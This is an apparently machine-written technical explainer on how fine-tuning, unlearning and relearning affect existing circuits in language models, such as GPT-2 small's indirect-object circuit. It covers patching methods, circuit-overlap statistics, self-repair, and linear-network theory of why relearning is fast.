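# How fine-tuning and relearning change a circuit that a language model already has

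## Circuits in language models and the ways training can change them

A circuit in a language model is a set of the model's internal parts, and the connections between them, that is enough to produce a particular behaviour. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what computations a trained network performs, have mapped circuits for small tasks such as choosing the right name to finish a sentence. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) points out that most of these maps describe a model only at the end of its first long training run. Developers then train models further to adapt them to new tasks and remove unwanted behaviours, and sometimes a removed behaviour comes back after a little more training.

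When a model loses a behaviour in training and later regains it, the old mechanism may be working again, or a new one may be producing the same answers. If the old mechanism was there all along, the training that seemed to remove the behaviour only suppressed it.

### The parts of a transformer

A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. The running example here is GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model from 2019. Like nearly all current language models, it is a transformer. Later circuit studies adopted the description of transformers in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021).

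At every token position, the model holds a long list of numbers called the residual stream. It starts as an encoding of the token and its position. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its output to it, so at any depth the stream is the sum of its starting value and the outputs of all earlier layers. Early layers affect later ones through the stream, which does no processing itself.

Attention heads move information between positions. A head computes a query at the position that receives information and a key at that position and every earlier one. How well the query matches each key determines how much weight (attention) the head gives to that key's position. The head then writes a transformed version of the information from those positions, weighted by attention, into the receiving position's stream. Separate sets of weights determine where a head takes information from and what it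 carries over. GPT-2 small has 12 heads in each layer, 144 in all. L9H9 means head 9 of layer 9, counting both from zero.

Each layer also has a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small feed-forward network that transforms the information at each position without moving it between positions. After the last layer, the model converts the final position's stream into logits, one score for every token in its vocabulary. A higher logit means that the token is more likely to come next. In a circuit, the nodes are the heads and MLP layers, and the edges are the connections through which one node affects another.

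### Ablation and patching

An attention head may attend to a word without the model using that information. To test whether a component matters, researchers can ablate it, which means disabling it and measuring how much worse the model performs the behaviour. The simplest method sets the component's output to zero, but later components may rely on its usual level of output, so many studies replace the output with its average over a set of prompts.

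Activation patching is more targeted. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the procedure. Researchers run the model on one prompt and save its activations. They then run it on a second prompt that differs in one respect, replace one component's activations with the saved ones, and measure how the logits change. If this restores the answer to the first prompt, that component's activations were sufficient to restore it. Copying activations from the second run into the first tests whether the component was necessary.

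These two tests can disagree. When either of two heads can do a job alone, breaking one changes nothing, while restoring either one brings the answer back. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports that different scoring metrics and ways of corrupting the prompt could lead to different conclusions. A finer variant, path patching, lets the change travel only along a chosen connection, which shows whether one head affects another directly. Cross-model activation patching copies activity between two versions of a model.

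### The circuit for indirect object identification

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mark and Rebecca went to the garden, Mark gave flowers to", where the natural next word is "Rebecca", the indirect object. The sentences were built from 15 templates and 100 first names. The paper's main measure was the logit difference, which in this example is Rebecca's logit minus Mark's. It averaged 3.56 over 100,000 prompts, and the model gave the correct name the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

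Only some other papers report a similar number. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, measured 98.9 to 99.8% for GPT-2 small and five models of the same design. But *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports about 80%, and *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) reports 57% and concludes that GPT-2 small does not solve the task at all. Differences in the prompts may account for some of this variation. When Wang and colleagues added one sentence that mentioned the indirect object again (such as "Rebecca had a good day"), the error rate rose from 0.7% to 23.4%. It seems safest to read their circuit as an account of how the model handles their templates.

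The circuit collects the names, drops the one that occurs twice, and outputs the one that is left. The model uses 26 attention heads in seven groups to carry out this simple method.

At the word "and", which follows the first "Mark", the previous token heads write to the residual stream that the preceding word was "Mark". When the model reaches the second "Mark", the duplicate token heads attend to the first one and record its position. The induction heads detect the repeat indirectly. They attend to "and" because the information written there matches the current word. Both kinds of head write to the stream at the second "Mark" to signal that the name is repeated and indicate its earlier position.

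At the final word, "to", the S-inhibition heads (S for subject) attend to the second "Mark" and bring that signal across. It goes into the queries of the name mover heads and lowers their attention to Mark. Wang and colleagues separated two ingredients in it, the identity of the repeated name and the position of its first occurrence, by patching in S-inhibition output from prompts in which one or both were reversed. The logit difference came out close to

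2.31 × position + 0.99 × identity

where each variable is 1 for the original signal and −1 for the reversed one, and identity is 0 when the signal refers to an unrelated name. Position therefore counts for more than twice as much as identity. With both reversed the logit difference fell from 3.55 to −3.16, which means that the model preferred Mark almost as strongly as it had preferred Rebecca.

With Mark suppressed, the name movers attend to Rebecca, copy her name and raise its logit. They seem to copy names in general. Wang and colleagues simulated each head attending perfectly to a name by passing the name through the head's copying weights. The name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with under 20% for an average head.

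Two negative name movers oppose the name movers by lowering Rebecca's logit. Wang and colleagues guessed that this hedges the prediction, which limits the loss when the model is confidently wrong. *Copy Suppression* (2023) ties the effect to the output of the name movers. When the negative heads instead received name mover output from prompts with unrelated names, they attended to the two candidate names about equally. On this account, the negative heads push down a name because earlier heads have promoted it.

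Wang and colleagues discovered the backup name movers by accident when they ablated all three name movers at once and the logit difference dropped by only 5%. Other heads, which had contributed little until then, took over the name movers' function within a single run of the model, without any training.

| Group | Heads | Active at | Attends mainly to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | L2H2, L4H11 | "and" | first "Mark" |
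| Duplicate token | L0H1, L0H10, L3H0 | second "Mark" | first "Mark" |
| Induction | L5H5, L5H8, L5H9, L6H9 | second "Mark" | "and" |
| S-inhibition | L7H3, L7H9, L8H6, L8H10 | "to" | second "Mark" |
| Name mover | L9H6, L9H9, L10H0 | "to" | "Rebecca" |
| Negative name mover | L10H7, L11H10 | "to" | "Rebecca" |
| Backup name mover | L9H0, L9H7, L10H1, L10H2, L10H6, L10H10, L11H2, L11H9 | "to" | varies by head |

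The circuit's faithfulness, the share of the full model's performance that it reproduces alone, is 87%. This was measured with all the MLP layers running, and the model needs them, since ablating the first one, or all the later ones together, makes the logit difference negative. Wang and colleagues also tried a harder test, removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and checking whether the two still agreed. They did for most choices of heads, but a search for bad cases found sets of heads for which the two differed by as much as 3.09, nearly the whole of the original effect. The model therefore has ways of doing the task that the circuit leaves out, and any later claim that "the circuit" has survived or returned leaves them out too.

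*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) reproduced the circuit's steps in the larger GPT-2 medium and found that part of the circuit is a more general routine for copying one item from a list of options. Training that changes this routine may well affect tasks that don't involve names.

### Kinds of further training

A language model is first pretrained to predict the next token across a huge body of text. Fine-tuning continues the training on narrower data. Full fine-tuning can change every weight, while LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the original weights and trains small additional matrices whose product is added to them. Removing the additions restores the old model exactly, but the old mechanism may not work while they are in place, so this has to be tested in each case.

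Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate given answers. Reinforcement learning (RL) has the model produce its own answers and makes the ones that earn a high reward more likely. Both methods work with either full fine-tuning or LoRA.

Unlearning is training meant to remove specified knowledge (the forget set) while keeping the rest (the retain set). Relearning is any later training after which a lost or removed behaviour returns, even if nobody intended it to. Reversal is a narrower case in which researchers train a behaviour away or corrupt it, then retrain on the original data to produce the post-reversal model. Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025) did this with GPT-2 small in *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, the source of the garden sentence. In one experiment, they fine-tuned the model on sentences that ended in a random name, such as "Stephanie", and then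 retrained it on the correct ones.

### Four things that can happen to a mechanism

If the model no longer answers "Rebecca" to the garden sentence after such training, but does so again after retraining, at least four different sequences of events could explain the result.

The mechanism may have been *preserved*. In that case, while the model was answering "Stephanie", the duplicate token heads still flagged Mark, and L9H9 still attended to Rebecca and copied her name, but some late component outweighed L9H9's output. Ablating that component would bring "Rebecca" back without retraining.

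L9H9 may instead have been *rebuilt in place*. In that case, it stopped copying Rebecca during the bad training, and retraining restored this function in the same position in the circuit.

A mechanism has *moved* if other components now do the job by the same method. For example, L10H10, a backup head in the original model, might have become the main name mover while L9H9 contributes nothing. Tigges and colleagues observed something similar in the Pythia models, a public family with copies saved throughout training, over 300 billion tokens of pretraining. Heads that performed a function at one stage later performed it weakly or not at all, but the models kept solving the task with the same overall algorithm. The study did not include fine-tuning, so it shows that a mechanism can move during training but not how often this happens when a lost behaviour returns.

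Finally, retraining may have replaced the mechanism with a different method, such as copying the second name in the sentence. This shortcut also yields "Rebecca" here, without checking for duplicate names. Swapping the first two names distinguishes the methods. After "When Rebecca and Mark went to the garden, Mark gave flowers to", the original method still yields "Rebecca", while the shortcut yields "Mark".

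A high score on the task is not enough to distinguish these histories. The five models that He and colleagues compared with GPT-2 small differ from one another only in random seed, the number that determines the random choices made in training. All six models are almost equally accurate, but by the researchers' criterion GPT-2 small needs three heads to carry the answer and each of the others needs two.

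Looking inside the original and final models can show whether the mechanism has moved to different heads or whether retraining has replaced it with a different computation. It can't distinguish a preserved mechanism from a rebuilt one, because in both cases L9H9 copies Rebecca in the original model and in the final one. The two cases differ only in the intermediate model. That model answers "Stephanie" in both cases, so someone has to examine its components to tell them apart.

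Chhabra and colleagues found that L9H9 no longer copied the indirect object in the corrupted model, but did so again in the post-reversal model. This is evidence that the mechanism was rebuilt in place, which comparing only the first and last models could not have provided. There is still some doubt about where the damage was, because they traced the corruption to the S-inhibition heads, which had come to suppress both names. A name mover such as L9H9 can stop copying the indirect object either because its own weights have changed or because the signals that reach it have. The test that Wang and colleagues used, passing names directly through a head's copying weights, would distinguish these causes. If L9H9 passed that test in the corrupted model, its copying would count as preserved, and the rebuilding would have taken place in the heads that feed it.

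## How to tell whether two models use the same circuit

Testing whether L9H9 still copies names covers only one head. To compare the whole circuit, researchers usually search for it in each model separately and compare the results. Shared heads are easy to list, but they can have different functions in the two models, and two searches of the same model don't always find the same heads.

### Overlap of heads and edges

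The Jaccard score is the number of parts that two circuits share, divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. It runs from 0 to 1. Suppose the circuit for the garden sentence has 26 heads before fine-tuning and 30 afterwards, with 22 heads in both. Then 34 heads appear in at least one circuit (26 + 30 − 22), and the score is 22/34, or about 0.65.

Chance alone would produce some overlap, but almost never 22 shared heads. Two sets of 26 and 30 heads drawn at random from GPT-2 small's 144 would share 26 × 30/144 = 5.4 heads on average, for a score of about 0.11.

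The margin over chance shrinks as circuits get larger. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) found a circuit of 297 of the 576 heads in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. After supervised fine-tuning on science questions, the circuit had about 265 heads and kept 52% of the original ones. After further training with reinforcement learning, it had about 296 and kept 68%. The paper doesn't compare these percentages with chance, but random sets of those sizes would contain 46% and 51% of the original heads. Reinforcement learning still preserved more of the circuit relative to chance, by 17 percentage points compared with 6 for supervised fine-tuning. But the 52% overlap is little evidence that supervised fine-tuning preserved half the circuit, since a random set of 265 heads would contain nearly as many of the original heads.

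A circuit for an unrelated task is a better baseline than random heads, because some components matter for nearly every task. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) compared the circuits that GPT-2 small uses for nine tasks, and every pair had a node score of at least about 0.25.

Two circuits can also have the same heads but different connections between them. The table below shows a hypothetical change in connections, using one head from each of five groups in the garden-sentence circuit.

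| Connection | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| L4H11 (previous token) → L5H5 (induction) | yes | yes |
| L3H0 (duplicate token) → L7H9 (S-inhibition) | yes | yes |
| L7H9 (S-inhibition) → L9H9 (name mover) | yes | yes |
| L5H5 (induction) → L7H9 (S-inhibition) | yes | no |
| L5H5 (induction) → L9H9 (name mover) | no | yes |

All five heads are in both circuits, so the node score is 1. The circuits share three of five edges, so the edge score is 0.6. Comparing only the heads would miss that the induction head now bypasses the S-inhibition head and feeds the name mover directly. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern in real fine-tuning, where edges changed two to three times as much as nodes on arithmetic tasks.

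The edge overlap expected by chance is tiny. Two random circuits of k edges each, drawn from E possible edges, share k²/E edges on average, which gives a Jaccard score of about k/(2E − k). Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, calculates a chance score of 0.003 for circuits of 200 edges in GPT-2 small. Nearly any pair of real circuits will score higher than that, so an above-chance score is weak evidence that two models use the same circuit.

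Overlap also gives a trivial edge the same weight as one that the whole task depends on. Hanna and colleagues found a node overlap score of 0.58 between the circuit for naming a thing's category (diamonds are gems) and the circuit for naming a capital's country. The category circuit had a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capitals task, but the capitals circuit had a faithfulness of only 0.2 on the category task. They concluded that middling overlap scores like this one are a poor guide to whether one circuit can replace another.

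### How researchers score edges

GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, counting a head's query, key and value inputs separately. Patching each one in turn is slow, so most recent comparisons rely on an estimate that Hanna and colleagues introduced, edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG). The score of the edge from component u to component v is

(z′ᵤ − zᵤ)ᵀ × (1/m) Σₖ₌₁…ₘ ∂L(z′ + (k/m)(z − z′)) / ∂zᵥ

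- zᵤ is u's output on the normal ("clean") sentence. z′ᵤ is its output on a corrupted sentence, in which a third name such as "Sally" replaces the second "Mark", so that no name repeats. The difference is how much u's output changes when the clue disappears. The raised T means that the formula multiplies this list of numbers by the gradient, entry by entry, and adds up the products.
- z and z′, without a subscript, are the token embeddings of the clean and corrupted sentences. The expression z′ + (k/m)(z − z′) is a blend of the two, k/m of the way from corrupted to clean.
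- L is the loss, usually the logit difference with its sign reversed. The derivative ∂L/∂zᵥ measures how strongly the loss responds to a small change in v's input while the model runs on that blend.
- The sum and the 1/m average this sensitivity over m blends. Hanna and colleagues used m = 5.

The product estimates how much the loss would rise if only this edge carried the corrupted signal. An older method, plain edge attribution patching, measures the sensitivity only on the clean sentence. If the loss is flat there, an edge can score zero even though corrupting it would change the answer. Researchers then build the circuit from the edges with the largest absolute scores, so it can also include edges that lower the correct answer's logit.

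EAP-IG still only estimates the effect of patching. On indirect object identification, the task in the garden sentence, Hanna and colleagues' EAP-IG circuits levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6 when they used the logit difference as the metric, while circuits from real patching quickly passed 0.8. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) attributes part of the problem to how EAP-IG averages gradients. It gives every blend equal weight, even if most of the change in u's output happens between two of them. The paper's variant, CEAP, weights each gradient by the change in u's output over that step. When the search was repeated on new samples of sentences, CEAP's circuits overlapped with one another at least as much as EAP-IG's did.

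### Running the old circuit inside the new model

A more direct test is to take the original circuit's list of edges, run the fine-tuned model on clean sentences, and feed corrupted activity through every edge that is not on the list. If the answer survives, the old connections are still enough. Hanna and colleagues normalise the result as

faithfulness = (c − b′) / (b − b′)

where c is the circuit's logit difference, b is the full model's on clean sentences, and b′ is the full model's on corrupted ones.

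Chhabra and colleagues made this kind of comparison after fine-tuning GPT-2 small on correct sentences for three epochs (three passes through the data), which raised the model's logit difference to 11.56. The circuit they found in the tuned model reached 11.50 on its own, and the original circuit reached about 9.3. The original heads therefore still produced about four-fifths of the logit difference, which the overlap score could not have shown.

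But the test runs on the new model's weights, so it shows only that the old components are still sufficient, and they could now work by a different method. A large circuit will also pass almost regardless of what training did. The circuits that Rojas Nunez and colleagues found contained about half of all heads, and they scored between 1.02 and 1.12 in the base model and in both trained ones.

The result also depends on what the test switches off. Many studies leave all the outputs of a selected component running, including connections that are not in the circuit. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) found that this can raise a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points, compared with keeping only the circuit's own connections. In the wiring example above, such a test would leave the new connection from L5H5 to L9H9 running because L5H5 belongs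 to the old circuit, so the rewired model would pass as unchanged.

The formula becomes unreliable for the middle model, which has lost the behaviour. Its b is close to b′, so the denominator is close to zero and the ratio can take almost any value. Wu and colleagues found the same effect in undamaged models, where the worst-scoring sentences were mostly ones on which the behaviour was weak. Raw logit differences are safer for a damaged model. High faithfulness also doesn't mean that a model does the task well, because a circuit can accurately reproduce the model's failures. Wang, Hu and colleagues got scores above 80% on four of their five arithmetic tasks before fine-tuning, when the models were still bad at them.

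### Copying activity between models

Cross-model activation patching tests components' outputs by copying them from one model into another. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024) introduced it to compare a base model with its fine-tuned versions. Suppose the damaged model completes the garden sentence with "Stephanie" instead of "Rebecca". Researchers run both models on the sentence and copy L9H9's output from the original into the damaged model. If the damaged model then answers "Rebecca", its later layers can still use a name mover's output, and the fault is in L9H9 or earlier.

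*Weight Patching* (2026) points out that activation patching finds where information takes effect while the model is running, but training may have changed the weights somewhere else. Copying only some of the activations narrows the search. Chhabra and colleagues fine-tuned a model on correct sentences, then copied only its attention patterns into the original model. Each head then attended where the tuned head did, but the original model still determined what the head carried over. The logit difference rose, so part of the improvement comes from where the heads attend.

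A transfer may fail only because researchers copied the wrong part of the model's activity. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026), the base model had an accuracy of 36.3%. Copying in the fine-tuned model's coordinates in a Fourier plane at one layer raised this to 37.3%, while copying in its activity along a small set of directions where the two models differed raised it to 73.0%. Researchers who tested only the Fourier plane might have concluded that the layer contributed little to the improvement.

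A successful transfer can mislead too, since the patched model is a hybrid that nobody trained. *Represented but misread* (2026) reports a case in which activity copied from a fine-tuned model at layer 12 moved the base model's score to −0.48, past the fine-tuned model's own score of −0.04. According to *Same Targets, Different Computation* (2026), patching can also activate pathways that are normally dormant. The paper measures how much the effect of swapping in the fine-tuned model's late layers depends on the early layers that come before them. It compares the effect of the swap after the base model's early layers with its effect after the fine-tuned model's early layers. If the two effects are equal, the change in the late layers works the same way with either model's early layers.

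### What each head does

The remaining comparison looks at a head's role, meaning where it attends and how its output moves the answer. For a name mover, the direct effect on the logit difference is roughly

o · (w_Rebecca − w_Mark)

where o is the head's output at the final word, after the model's last rescaling step, and each w is the direction that the final layer uses to score that name. A positive value favours Rebecca.

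A head can stay in a circuit while its role changes. L10H10 was a backup name mover in the original circuit, so it counts as shared if it is still there after fine-tuning. Chhabra and colleagues found that after three epochs of fine-tuning on correct sentences, it attended to names as a main name mover does, and its direct effect had grown from 0.4 to 1.8. Overlap alone would not have shown this change, and neither would the whole-layer similarity measures that some unlearning studies use, because they don't separate one head from another.

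Researchers need path patching to study heads that work through other heads, such as the S-inhibition heads, because direct effects reveal little about them. Even a matching role doesn't prove that the mechanism matches. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite work by Franco and colleagues (2026) in which the same name mover received different internal signals when the wording of the prompt changed, but still moved names.

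### Searching the same model twice

Two searches of the same unchanged model can find different circuits, so it helps to know how much they differ before attributing a difference between models to training. Bayat Makou and colleagues repeated their search on fresh sequences for a simple copying task. The edge overlap between repeated searches averaged about 0.80 in the smallest Pythia model (70 million parameters) and 0.39 in the largest one they tested (1.4 billion). An overlap of 0.39 between a model and its fine-tuned descendant could look like heavy rewiring even if a second search of the original would have scored no better.

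Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, resampled the test sentences 100 times and ran EAP-IG on each sample. The circuits had an average overlap of 0.56 across three models and three tasks, below the 0.8 that the paper tentatively suggests as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. Changing the scoring method could lower the overlap further. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, some settings gave a circuit that overlapped less than 0.1 with the most typical one. That result probably exaggerates the problem, because the circuits for indirect object identification in that comparison were poor. They had only 3 to 12 edges, so one edge more or less changed the overlap a lot, and they disagreed with the full model's answer on about 70% of sentences or more.

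Mahale ran the widest sweep, with 15,840 combinations of settings on GPT-2 small and indirect object identification. About half produced a circuit that met his criteria, and the median pair shared 4% of their edges. Much of this low overlap must come from size, since some circuits had 10 edges and others 10,000, and a 10-edge circuit can't overlap by more than 1% with one that has 1,000. But with size held fixed, two circuits still led to different conclusions about whether the behaviour was mainly in early, middle or late layers 27% of the time. The choice of evaluation metric affected the conclusions most, while the random seed, which only picked the prompts, hardly mattered. Mahale tested one model on one task, and his grid includes combinations that few researchers would choose.

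The evidence on how a prompt's wording affects the circuit is less consistent. Méloux and colleagues found an average circuit overlap of 0.80 when they paraphrased the prompts. Wu and colleagues found almost no overlap between the circuits for two groups of sentence templates in subject–verb agreement, but Méloux and colleagues did not paraphrase prompts for that task.

A comparison of models before and after training should use the same sentences, metric, settings and circuit size, and repeat the search several times in each model. Bayat Makou and colleagues suggest keeping only the edges that most runs select. The overlap between the two models' circuits can then be judged against a floor, which is the overlap expected by chance or with an unrelated task's circuit, and a practical ceiling, which is the overlap between circuits found by repeated searches of the original model.

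### Self-repair

Other heads can compensate for an ablated one, as the backup name movers do in GPT-2 small. Researchers call this self-repair, or the Hydra effect. It makes the ablated head look less important than it was, and it can do this by different amounts in the two models.

Suppose L9H9 adds 2 to the logit difference. When researchers ablate it in the original model, the backup heads make up 1.8, so the measured loss is only 0.2. Fine-tuning then turns those backups into regular name movers. Because they are already active, they no longer compensate for the loss of L9H9. Ablating it now lowers the logit difference by the full 2, so its measured importance has grown tenfold even though the head hasn't changed.

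Self-repair can also make a mechanism appear to have moved. If corrupted training disables the main name movers, the backups may take over immediately, without any retraining. To guard against both errors, researchers can measure each head's direct effect before ablating anything, hold later heads at their usual outputs during the ablation, or ablate a head together with its backups.

### One computation, several circuits

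More than one circuit may correctly explain the same behaviour, so even a perfect search may not produce a single right answer. Bayat Makou and colleagues describe an earlier study in which Méloux and colleagues listed every valid explanation of some very small networks and often found several different circuits that reproduced a network's behaviour without error.

Their own experiments suggest that this happens in language models too. They searched for circuits separately on groups of rarer and more common words, in a task where the model sees a sequence such as A B C D and later has to complete A B C with D. The circuits did not reliably differ in function, even though their different structures suggested separate mechanisms for rare and common words. Edges that the search had picked for only one group helped the other groups nearly as much, and in every model above 70 million parameters,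 the edges shared by most groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

Bayat Makou and colleagues checked whether such transfer tests would make everything look interchangeable. They trained small transformers to copy from the prompt under one cue and to answer from memory under another, and the tests detected two separate mechanisms.

Mahale, by contrast, found that his circuits also agreed no more than chance would predict on a functional measure, so he rejects the idea that they were versions of one mechanism. The results may differ because he varied the analysis settings, while Bayat Makou and colleagues kept theirs fixed and varied the words. Either way, a low edge score should not count as evidence that training replaced a mechanism until someone has run each model's circuit in the other model and checked whether the heads perform the same functions.

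### The models to compare

A strong study of relearning needs five models.

| Model | How to make it | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Original | no further training | how the mechanism worked at first |
| Changed | train the behaviour away | whether the mechanism still works while the behaviour is absent |
| Relearned | retrain the changed model | which mechanism produces the behaviour once it returns |
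| Retrained control | give the original the same retraining, without the change | what retraining does to an intact circuit |
| Newcomer | give the same retraining to a model that never had the behaviour | what retraining builds from scratch |

The retrained control matters because retraining changes circuits even in a model that never lost the behaviour. Suppose two circuit searches on the original model give an edge overlap of 0.60, but the original and relearned models have an overlap of only 0.45. Part of the circuit seems to have changed. If the retrained control also has an overlap of 0.45 with the original, retraining accounts for the whole drop. If its overlap is 0.58, losing and regaining the behaviour probably changed the circuit.

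Researchers can use the newcomer, a model that learns the behaviour for the first time, to test whether the task and training data push any similar model towards the same method. If the newcomer also learns that method, finding it in the relearned model is weak evidence that anything survived the removal. Ideally, the newcomer starts from the same random weights as the original and gets the same pretraining, minus the examples that teach the behaviour. If the starting weights differ, head L9H9 in one model has no special connection to L9H9 in the other, so researchers can compare heads only by their roles.

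Pretraining a second model that has never learned the task takes a lot of compute, so this control is much easier to include in small experiments than in large ones. It also provides a baseline for relearning speed. If it learns the task in as few steps as the changed model needs to relearn it, the quick relearning is not evidence that the old mechanism was still there.

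## Why relearning can be faster than learning

In the 1880s the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus tested his own memory and found that he could relearn a forgotten list with less practice than he had needed to learn it the first time. Psychologists call this reduction savings. If someone needs 20 repetitions the first time and 12 the second, the savings are (20 − 12)/20, or 40%. Savings can show that some memory of the list remains even when a person can't recall any of it.

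Neural networks show savings too, and sometimes retraining on a few lost items brings back others. *Using Fast Weights to Deblur Old Memories* (Hinton and Plaut, 1987) describes a network with 10 inputs, 100 hidden units and 10 outputs that was trained on 100 random pairs of ten-digit binary patterns until it had learned them all. Training it on five new pairs then worsened its performance on the original ones. When the network was retrained on 50 of the original pairs, its performance on the other 50 at first improved almost as much. The same happened when it was retrained on only 10.

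The pairs were random, so the network couldn't have worked out the missing answers from a rule. Hinton and Plaut's explanation was that the network stores each pair across many connections, which it shares with other pairs. Retraining on some pairs therefore pushes all the weights back towards their old values, which improves recall of the other pairs too. Their network also had a second, temporary weight on each connection, but they noted that the analysis applies just as well without it.

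### Free-lunch learning

*Free-Lunch Learning* (Stone and Jupp, 2007) proved how large this effect is in a simple linear network. The network has n weights, w, and its output for an input x is w · x, the sum of each weight times its matching input. It learns two sets of items, A1 and A2, with no more items in total than weights. We write w₀ for the weights that answer every item correctly.

Forgetting adds to the weights a random change v that is equally likely to point in any direction. An item in A2 with input x now has a squared error of (v · x)². The network then retrains on only the n₁ items in A1.

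Each step of gradient descent on A1 adds multiples of the A1 inputs to the weights, so the weights can change only within the n₁-dimensional space those inputs span. The vector v has a part inside that space, v_in, and a part perpendicular to it, v_out. Retraining removes v_in completely, because any remainder would cause an error on A1. It does not change v_out, which causes no error on A1 because it is perpendicular to every A1 input.

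Since v points in a random direction, v_in accounts on average for n₁/n of its squared length. If the entries of the A2 inputs are also random, with mean zero and variance σ², the expected squared error on an A2 item is σ² times the squared length of whatever remains of v:

before retraining: σ²‖v‖²

after retraining: σ²‖v‖² × (1 − n₁/n)

When a network relearns n₁ items, its error on A2 falls by the fraction n₁/n, where n is the number of weights, even though the network never retrained on A2. For example, relearning 40 items in a network with 100 weights removes 40% of the error on A2. Stone and Jupp ran 1,000 simulations with 100 weights and 50 relearned items and found that this error fell by about half, which matches the formula.

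This holds on average, but a single run can have the opposite result. With two weights and one item in each set, relearning one item improves the other about 68% of the time. The probability approaches 100% as the network grows, provided both sets grow with it. Stone and Jupp also proved that learning the same number of new items restores less on average than relearning old ones, so the benefit doesn't come from extra training alone.

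### When relearning some items doesn't help the rest

If every A2 input is perpendicular to every A1 input, v_in contributes nothing to the error on A2, so removing it doesn't reduce that error. In a large network, two random inputs with mean zero are close to perpendicular, so relearning one item barely helps any other. The benefit in the formula is the sum of many small contributions.

The transfer also shrinks when a network has more weights than it needs. Relearning 90 items removes 90% of the error with 100 weights but only 9% with 1,000. A language model has far more weights than a typical retraining set has examples, so the formula would predict almost no transfer. But the formula assumes random inputs, whereas sentences share words, grammar and subject matter, and Hinton and Plaut expected shared regularities to increase the transfer. The linear result is therefore a poor guide to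 how much transfer to expect in a language model.

The effect of relearning also depends on the direction in which forgetting moves the weights. Stone and Jupp (2008) proved in *Falling towards Forgetfulness* that if forgetting shrinks all the weights towards zero, relearning some items makes the others worse on average. If every weight halves, every answer halves too, so an A2 item whose correct answer is d gets d/2. Retraining on A1 restores the part of w₀ that lies in the space spanned by the A1 inputs. The resulting change to an A2 answer depends on the A1 items, so it is as likely to be in the wrong direction as the right one. For 100 weights, two sets of 50 items and targets with a variance of 1, the expected squared error on A2 rises from 0.25 to about 0.5.

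Training that removes a behaviour follows gradients chosen to change particular answers, so it doesn't move the weights in a random direction. The fraction n₁/n doesn't depend on how far the weights have moved, although some unlearning researchers use distance in weight space to predict relearning. The theorem explains how partial retraining can restore more than it covers, but researchers have to check whether this happens after each kind of removal.

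### A model with two parts

Free-lunch learning treats all weights alike. But in a circuit, some components produce a signal that later ones use, and training may damage one group more than the other. In the simplest model of this, an upstream part produces a signal of strength c and a downstream part multiplies it by a gain g, so the output is gc. This model is only an illustration, and nobody has shown that a language model's circuit follows the same equations.

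Let the target be t and the loss ½(gc − t)². Under gradient flow, an idealised form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps, the two parts change at the rates

dg/dτ = −(gc − t)c

dc/dτ = −(gc − t)g

where τ is training time. The larger c is, the faster g changes, and the reverse. The rate of change of g² − c² is 2g(dg/dτ) − 2c(dc/dτ), and the two terms cancel, so g² − c² keeps its starting value throughout training. *The Map Behind the Flow* (2026) describes this as a classical conservation law of linear networks, and *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2025) gives the version for whole weight matrices in neighbouring layers.

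If g = 0.5 and c = 2, the output is 1 and g² − c² is −3.75. Training the output to zero requires one of the two numbers to reach zero. Because g² − c² stays at −3.75, it must be g, which leaves c at √3.75, or about 1.94. The behaviour has gone, but the upstream part, c, has lost only 3% of its strength. Setting the gain, g, back to 0.5 would give an output of 0.97 without any retraining.

To relearn the behaviour, we set the target to 1 again and take one ordinary gradient step with a learning rate of 0.1. The gain rises from 0 to 0.194, and the output rises from 0 to 0.375. The same step changes a nearly untrained model with g = c = 0.01 much less, because each part's gradient is scaled by the other part, which is only 0.01. Its output rises from 0.00010 to 0.00012, so the first model's increase is about 18,000 times as large.

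In general, the output changes at a rate of (t − gc)(g² + c²), so for a given error, the model learns faster when g² + c² is larger. Other starting points give different results.

| Before removal | When retraining begins | g² + c² |
|---|---|---|
| g = 0.5, c = 2 | g = 0, c = 1.94 | 3.75 |
| g = 2, c = 0.5 | g = 1.94, c = 0 | 3.75 |
| g = 1, c = 1 | g = 0.1, c = 0.1 (removal stopped at an output of 0.01) | 0.02 |
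| never trained | g = 0.01, c = 0.01 | 0.0002 |

The upstream part remains in the first row only because it started out stronger. In the second row, the upstream part disappears and the gain remains, yet relearning starts just as fast. When the two parts start out equal, they shrink together, and relearning is much slower. So the model is no reason to expect that removal usually leaves the early parts of a circuit intact.

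With gradient flow, relearning in the first row ends at exactly g = 0.5 and c = 2, the only positive values that give an output of 1 and keep g² − c² at −3.75. Relearning restores the original solution by rebuilding the gain in place and using the upstream signal that was preserved. The untrained model ends at a different solution, g = c = 1, which produces the same output.

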